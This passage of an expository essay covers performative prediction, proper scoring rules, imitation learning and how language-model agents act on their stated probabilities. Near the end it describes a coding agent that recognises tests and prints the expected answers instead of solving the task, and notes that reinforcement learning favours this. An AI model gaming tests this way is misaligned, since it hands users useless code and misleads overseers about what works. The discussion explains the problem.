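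Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a model can harm patients without its AUC falling, in a simple setting where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature. Before the model is introduced, either everyone receives the treatment or no one does. Afterwards, doctors treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, and the mix of patients stays the same. The AUC cannot fall if the treatment does not make the predicted outcome less likely in either group. Using the model is harmful if doctors stop treating a group that benefited from the treatment, or start treating a group that the treatment harms.

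Both conditions hold if the predicted outcome is survival, everyone used to get an effective treatment, and doctors now withhold it from patients with a poor prognosis. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past patients. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, the AUC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

If doctors start giving an effective drug to people whom a model predicts are at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though using it was saving lives.

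Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either no group's treatment changed or the change had no effect. The theorem applies to a model that predicts a single risk for each patient. A model that predicts a separate risk for each treatment, as the SAHELI network did for calls to mothers, can stay calibrated while it improves decisions.

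Once doctors stop giving a treatment to a group of patients, they stop learning whether it works for that group. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a possible rule for ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule excludes patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. This group might include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received the treatment.

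### Stable forecasts and good forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. One of their examples is a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it expects him to default, which makes default more likely. If $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, the performative risk is

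$$\text{PR}(\theta)=E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

the model's average loss on the data it helps to produce. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data that *this* model produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

A stable forecast need not be optimal, and neither has to be good for the people affected. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces $q$, the chance of a run becomes

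$$q-\tfrac32(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

The table adds the expected scores for six announcements.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance of a run | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.079 | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.061 | 0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | Infinite |

Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are all stable and perfectly calibrated. The 10% and 90% announcements do equally well on both scores, although depositors would much prefer 10%. A newspaper that starts just above 60% and keeps correcting its forecast to match what happened will end up at 90%, while one that starts just below will end up at 10%.

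Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the data respond more strongly and retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

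*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomize can always find approximately calibrated forecasts, however people respond to them. But such forecasts can be almost useless. In the paper's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could get here. If she announced 100%, the event would happen 99% of the time and her score would be 0.01. Whether she should do that depends on whether anyone wants the event to happen, which the Brier score doesn't measure.

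### Rewarding a forecaster for the outcome it causes

In the bank example, a forecaster who wants the best Brier score should announce a 100% chance of a run, and one who wants the best log loss should announce about 97%. Both announcements are false, but they score well because they make a run very likely, and so make the outcome more predictable. Proper scores reward honesty only when the forecast doesn't change the event's probability.

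Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper score, there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is dishonest even though exactly one honest forecast exists. If people's responses vary smoothly and are drawn from a broad enough distribution, an honest forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never the best-scoring one. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

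For yes-or-no events, some scores make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. These scores have to penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. If 10% and 90% would both be honest forecasts, the forecaster would still prefer one to the other, and might prefer 90%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

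Retraining avoids this incentive if each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed. When retraining converges, it produces an honest forecast, but which one depends on the starting point, as with the newspaper.

Another approach is to forecast the outcome of each possible action separately. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever it expects many Covid cases, and so prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and therefore to many cases. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be right, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the decision on distancing and nothing else influences both that decision and the number of cases.

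Conditional forecasts create an incentive to lie, because nobody can score the forecast for an action that isn't taken. Suppose a television campaign has a 50% chance of success and a print campaign a 25% chance, and the firm runs whichever has the better forecast. If the expert forecasts both honestly, the firm runs the television campaign and his expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If he instead says 20% for television and stays honest about print, the firm runs the print campaign and his expected score is 0.19, but the firm's chance of success falls by half.

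In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments would make an expert recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. They prove that all such schemes amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose an expert thinks a firm's advertising campaign has a 50% chance of success on television and a 25% chance in print. If the firm pays him $1 when the campaign succeeds, he expects 50 cents from recommending television and 25 cents from recommending print, so he recommends television. The firm can also offer him more shares at gradually rising prices. He stops buying when the price reaches 50 cents, which reveals his estimate of the chance of success.

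This corrects the recommendation, but the firm learns only the expected payoff of the recommended action. It cannot also reward the forecaster for accurately predicting other things, such as the risk of a disaster, because he would then favor actions whose results are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues find an exception when the firm knows that the expected payoffs of any two actions differ by more than some amount. The firm can then also reward accuracy with a proper score too small to outweigh that difference.

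Decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed, have similar limits. Traders bet on the outcome of each action in a separate market, the firm takes the action with the best price, and trades in the other markets are cancelled. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, a market with good incentives cannot let anyone bet against the project, because that person would profit from a bad decision. It also cannot reward people for how far they move the forecast toward the truth, as ordinary prediction markets do.

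Another remedy is to use two or more forecasters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest for accuracy, none of them gains by influencing which action the decision maker takes. A forecaster who steered her toward a predictable action would make the task easier for its rivals too. So far, the evidence that this works in practice comes from a toy environment.

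### What it costs to restore the link

Choosing actions at random makes predictive accuracy a better guide to good decisions again. If a coin flip had decided which pneumonia patients went to intensive care, 11% would have died there and 22% on the ward, and the model with the lowest log loss would have predicted a lower risk of death in intensive care. But randomizing gives some patients worse care. In this example, most of the patients whom the coin flip moved from intensive care to the ward would be severely ill, and the move would raise their average risk of death from 18% to 36%. Caruana and colleagues write that randomizing care is usually unethical.

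Randomizing less often costs less but provides less evidence. If an action $a$ has probability $\phi(a)$ and the average excess log loss over all cases is $D$, then the excess on cases with that action is at most $D/\phi(a)$. By Pinsker's inequality, the average error in its predicted probabilities is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2\,\phi(a)}}.$$

With an excess of 0.005, this is 7 percentage points for a treatment that half the patients receive and 50 points for one that 1% receive.

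Randomizing can also keep a paid expert honest. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a method by Chen, Kash and colleagues in which the decision maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the action taken. If the firm runs the print campaign 1% of the time, it multiplies the score for that forecast by 100. The expert then has as much reason to be honest about print as about television. But the firm must sometimes run a campaign it believes is worse, and its payments to the expert vary greatly.

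When nobody can randomize, an analyst can rely on causal assumptions instead. If the hospital had recorded severity, an analyst could have calculated the death rates separately for severe and mild cases and averaged them, which gives the correct 11% and 22%. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and if some patients of each kind received each treatment. The first assumption might be false, and log loss on the same records cannot show whether it is. The second fails in the asthma example because every asthma patient went to the hospital, so the 30% risk at home would have to come from another study or from medical knowledge.

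A hospital that only wants to know whether a model helps can directly test the decisions made with it. In a 2023 version of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This comparison requires no assumption about why doctors chose past treatments, but it does require enough caregivers and patients to detect a difference. The result applies to the model as those caregivers used it, so retraining the model or changing the treatment threshold could change its effect.

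## Language models trained to predict and then used as agents

A language model writes one token at a time, and pretraining minimizes its log loss on each token. An agent built on the model may write thousands of tokens for a task, including its reasoning and the commands it runs. The task succeeds or fails as a whole, so even a very small error per token can matter.

### How small errors add up

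The log loss of a text is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, and excess log loss adds up in the same way. If $D_t$ is the expected excess on token $t$ given the tokens before it, a task of $H$ tokens has a total excess of

$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{H}D_t.$$

Suppose the model learned from an expert, acts by sampling from its own predictions, and earns a payoff between 0 and 1 for the whole task. Its average payoff can fall short of the expert's by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. (The one-step regret bound is twice as large because it covers someone who picks the best-looking action.)

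The table assumes an excess of 0.001 per token. The last column applies when the expert always writes the same tokens and the model's error is the same on each of them.

| Tokens in the task | Total excess | Largest possible shortfall | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.7% |

The damage depends on where the errors fall. If an expert writes "big" and "large" equally often and the model gives "big" a 52% chance, the excess loss is almost 0.001. A thousand such errors would do no harm. But about the same total could come from a single token, such as a command that the expert always gets right and the model gets right only 37% of the time. An agent with an average excess loss of 0.001 over 1,000 tokens could therefore be excellent or fail most of its tasks.

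### When mistakes compound

A mistake can also take an agent into situations that its training did not cover. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors compound in programs that learn to act by copying an expert's demonstrations, giving a regret bound that grows with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a driving program has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step and never returns. Over 100 steps, it spends 4.9 steps off the road on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered at once. Over 1,000 steps, it spends an average of 368 off the road instead of 1.

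Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction. In a later method called DAgger, the expert says what she would have done in the situations the learner reached. This teaches the learner to recover from its mistakes, but the expert must be available during training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that log loss can prevent this growth without further help from the expert. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward, $n$ the number of complete demonstrations and $M$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with 95% confidence

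$$\text{regret}\le\frac{8R\,\ln(40M)}{n}.$$

With a million policies, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee regret of at most 1% of $R$, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof is based on whole demonstrations instead of single steps. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. A disagreement reduces total reward by at most $R$. Minimizing log loss over whole demonstrations keeps the chance of any disagreement small.

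This is consistent with the driving example, which kept the error per step fixed as the task grew longer. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, its error per step falls as the tasks get longer. If it doesn't share parameters across steps, regret grows with task length, as the next table shows for a fixed number of demonstrations.

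| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | Does not grow | Grows in proportion to $H$ |
| Each step can earn a reward | Grows in proportion to $H$ | Grows in proportion to $H^2$ |

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards scaled to a fixed total, regret did not grow with the length of the task. A test on language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

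Language models use the same parameters for every token, which helps them under the theorem. But the theorem also requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly and that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, whereas human writers continue the same text in many ways. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues prove that regret can shrink only as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, and that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$ when each step earns a reward. The guarantee also covers only tasks like those in the demonstrations.

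### Why a better predictor can be a worse starting point

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, or have it produce several answers and keep the best. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that log loss could keep improving while success over many attempts got worse.

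Their explanation is that making many attempts helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of giving good answers. They measure this with a coverage profile, the share of responses in the data that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than in the data. The model is unlikely to produce any of those responses in about $N$ attempts, so a lower share is better.

As an example, suppose each question has one right answer, which the training data always gives.

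| | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer | 10% on every question | 90% on four fifths of questions, 0.01% on the rest |
| Log loss | 2.30 | 1.93 |
| Success with one attempt | 10% | 72% |
| Success with the best of 100 attempts | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Responses not covered at $N=100$ | 0% | 20% |

The uneven model has lower log loss and is more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but the steady model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model sometimes produces.

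Low log loss guarantees some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that the uncovered share is at most $D/\ln(N/e)$, where $D$ is the excess log loss of the whole response and $N$ is the number of attempts. But $D$ generally grows with response length. When $D=5$, lowering this bound to 10% would take about $10^{22}$ attempts.

In practice, coverage is usually much better than excess log loss implies, because a few rare responses can make log loss very large. If a response has a 0.1% chance and never appears in the training data, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The model's excess log loss is then infinite, but the uncovered share is only 0.1%. Chen and colleagues prove that training on the next token tends to improve coverage faster than log loss, with little or no dependence on length if the model class contains the true distribution. In their graph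 task, excess log loss grew in proportion to length while coverage stayed about the same.

A developer choosing between saved versions of a model should therefore not rely on log loss alone. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between the versions. In their test, the models chosen this way performed better when allowed many attempts than those chosen by log loss.

### Copying people's mistakes

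A perfect predictor of human text also predicts the errors in it. Suppose 70% of people answer a question correctly. A model that samples from perfect predictions of their answers is right 70% of the time, and it answers three such questions all correctly only 34% of the time. Always giving the most likely answer would avoid these errors, but it would do worse than sampling on any question that most people get wrong.

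*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probability judgments often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. Minimizing log loss on human text does not push a model to correct such errors.

The probability of a sentence also differs from the probability that it is true. If 90% of articles about an election predict that one candidate will win, a good model of those articles gives a 90% probability that her name appears as the predicted winner, even if the polls imply that she has a 60% chance of winning. The model could be perfectly calibrated about what the articles say and still be badly calibrated about who wins elections.

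Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why a calibrated base model (one with no training after pretraining) will state falsehoods. Suppose the model has to complete a sentence giving the birthday of someone it knows nothing about. Texts of this kind nearly always give a date, so the model minimizes its log loss by spreading its probability over all 365 dates. Any date it writes is then almost certainly wrong. Writing "I don't know" would be more honest, but a model that gave those words a high probability would have a much higher log loss.

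Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More training text would help only if it repeated those facts.

### Copying luck

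Developers can ask a predictive model for better results than people usually get. Decision Transformer (2021) learns from records of past actions and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To make it act, the user specifies a high return, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it.

Suppose players choose between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a coin flip that pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails. Half of the players in the records chose each option. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for action $a$ given the return $g$ is

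$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{P(a)\,P(g\mid a)}{P(g)}.$$

Only players who flipped the coin got 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always flips the coin and earns 0.5 on average. If the user asks for 0.6 instead, the model takes the sure payoff and earns more. It has no excess log loss in either case, because it correctly predicts what players who got that return did.

If a model is asked for a total of 10 over ten such choices, it flips the coin on each choice. It reaches 10 once in 1,024 attempts and averages 5, when it could have had 6 on every attempt.

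This problem does not arise in tasks where the same actions always lead to the same result, such as solving a maze. For tasks that involve chance, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) suggest in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the user ask for an average return over similar attempts instead of the return from a single attempt. Here the sure payoff averages 0.6 and the gamble averages 0.5, so a model asked for the higher average takes the sure payoff. A chatbot asked to write like a very successful investor may have the same weakness, because many investors with the highest returns took large risks and were lucky.

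### Treating its own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe another problem in *Shaking the Foundations*. An expert's action often reveals something she knew about the situation. A model that imitates her but lacks that knowledge may treat its own action as evidence about the situation, as if the expert had chosen it.

Suppose half of all patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection and the other half have a viral one. Doctors examine them and prescribe antibiotics in 90% of bacterial cases and 10% of viral ones. The records include the prescriptions but not the examinations. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that half of the patients get antibiotics, and that a patient who got them has a 90% chance of having a bacterial infection.

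If the model takes the doctor's place, it prescribes antibiotics to half of its patients at random. It then estimates that each patient given antibiotics has a 90% chance of having a bacterial infection, when the true chance is 50%. This overconfidence might lead it to skip a useful test. In the earlier notation, the model uses $P(\text{bacterial}\mid\text{antibiotics})$ in place of $P(\text{bacterial}\mid do(\text{antibiotics}))$.

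Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its actions as interventions, so that it learns about hidden facts from what it observes and not from what it chose to do. The model can learn to do this from suitable training data. If developers train it on records of its own prescriptions, half of the patients it gave antibiotics to will have bacterial infections, so minimizing log loss on those records leads it to predict 50%.

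### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A user who asks a model for a probability may assume that the model would act on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's probability for an event, then told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

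Each model bet on the side favored by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. Deferring partly to the market does not explain this, because a model that moved its probability partway toward the market's would still bet on the same side. Random variation might explain some cases where the model's probability was close to the market's. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, and their bets were fairly consistent when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff the models were supposed to maximize.

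Well-calibrated models were not reliably consistent. In another test, Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability given after seeing all the measurements predicted diabetes less well than the earlier one. But the models had to answer with a single character, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

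Newer models do better. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has, also seeing its decision should not help an observer predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of having the disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If a larger share of that group turns out to be ill, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its stated probabilities.

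In all 16 combinations of model and disease, the decision contained some information that the stated probability left out. An observer who used the decision as well as the stated probability could reduce the squared error of a prediction by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the problem.

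In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 versions of each question in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some versions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and gave a probability threshold, how bad each kind of error would be, or the terms of a bet. A threshold of 20%, for example, is equivalent to treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet that wins 4 or loses 1.

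For the most capable models, a single hidden number per case predicted most of the answers, and one stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. GPT-5.6 Terra used a threshold close to the one it was given, however the decision was described. Weaker models often changed their threshold with the wording, and many needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet.

These tests do not measure accuracy, since a model can act consistently on a wrong probability. The probability a model states can also change between attempts. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. Someone who asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another may therefore get answers based on different beliefs.

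*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, but that models trained further on a narrow task often did. A model's results may therefore not hold after such training.

In longer tasks, a model's actions have more chances to diverge from its knowledge. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tasked the small model gpt-oss-20b with collecting a key and reaching a goal on a grid. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

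As it reasoned, the model also switched from favoring a best move to favoring a worse one in 161 instances. In 66 of these, it correctly answered six questions about its surroundings both before and after the switch, so more knowledge of the grid would not have prevented those mistakes.

The model's earlier reasoning strongly influenced its choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues replaced that reasoning with reasoning from a different position, the model gave the move that suited the other position a probability of about 60% to 67%, and its original choice only 13% to 17%. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar problem, but here the researchers supplied the misleading text, and the experiment did not test whether the model's beliefs about the grid had changed.

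Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the agent lost by not acting on its apparent beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 before the agent reasoned to 0.268 afterward. The estimate is rough because the value model behind it predicted only 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves.

### Adding an explicit decision step

One remedy is to use the model only for forecasts and let a separate program choose the action with the highest expected payoff. This avoids the failures in KellyBench, where agents wrote bet-sizing functions but never used them. If the payoffs change, the user can also update them without retraining the model.

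The program needs a forecast of what would happen after each action, which records of other people's actions may not provide. It also needs a list of actions to compare. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-token commands, so the model would have to propose a short list, and the program could do no better than the best action on it. Choosing the action with the highest forecast value also introduces the optimizer's curse.

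The program receives only the stated probability, so it cannot use any other information the model has. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is small for the best models in some medical tasks, but larger for others.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, written for practitioners, Roitman (2026) recommends small models that give a probability for each option in one step and are trained with log loss or the Brier score. Both are proper scores, unlike accuracy, which counts forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same answer. Such models suit frequent, simple choices, such as whether to block a message.

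Roitman also argues that language models are wasteful for this purpose. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", a user can estimate its probability by asking many times, but getting within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence can take 385 answers. A user can also ask the model for a probability directly, which Smolin and Wilder found worked well for the strongest models. Roitman objects that these stated probabilities are often badly calibrated.

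The argument for proper scores is strongest when a model has many users, or when a user's costs may change. If a small model will only ever be used for one decision with a known threshold, decision-focused learning may work better, as it did for the shopkeeper whose model of demand was wrong.

### Training on outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. This can fix all three problems described above. A common human mistake earns a low reward however often people make it. With enough attempts, the sure 0.6 earns more than the coin flip, so the model learns to take it. The results come from the model's own actions, so it can learn what those actions do.

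The cost is that its probabilities may stop describing its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues note that many developers reward a model for good results but penalize it for moving away from its earlier behavior. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new probabilities to the old, the best new probability of an answer is proportional to

$$\text{old probability}\times e^{\text{average reward}/\beta}.$$

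Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and the model says "yes" 70% of the time. It gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so "yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$, the new odds in favor of "yes" are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}\approx127,$$

so the model now says "yes" 99% of the time. This is a better policy, since it is right 70% of the time instead of 58%. But anyone who reads the 99% as a forecast will be far too confident.

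In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before this kind of training to 0.074 afterwards.

The rewards can also be wrong. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. A genuine solution passes 60% of the time. A program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers passes 95% of the time but is useless to the customer. Reinforcement learning favors the useless program, and more training makes the agent write it more often. A model trained only to predict would write such programs about as often as they appear in its training text. Similarly, the reward for the Bitcoin model in *The Losing Winner* ignored how far the price moved.

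### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. The total is

$$y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then

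$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that calibration improved substantially with no loss of accuracy.

Log loss would not be a safe replacement for the Brier score here, as the table shows.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier score | Expected reward with log loss |
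|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would score better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Both scores are proper, but log loss penalizes uncertainty so heavily that the penalty can outweigh the reward for being right. A smaller weight on log loss would reduce the problem.

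Kalai and colleagues suggest changing how tests score wrong answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. The test would state the threshold in the question, so that a model could learn to be more cautious for some users than for others.

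Good calibration does not correct a faulty reward. A coding agent that prints the expected test answers instead of computing them could be perfectly calibrated about passing the tests while its users get code that doesn't work. For calibration to help, the agent's confidence has to be about the result the user wants, and someone has to be able to check whether that result happened.

When that is possible, a confidence estimate also helps with long tasks. The agent can forecast whether its whole attempt will succeed, which is a single yes-or-no event no matter how many tokens it takes. If the forecast is calibrated and a user gains 1 when an attempt succeeds but loses 9 when it fails, the user can let the agent proceed only when its confidence is above 90% and otherwise do the task another way.
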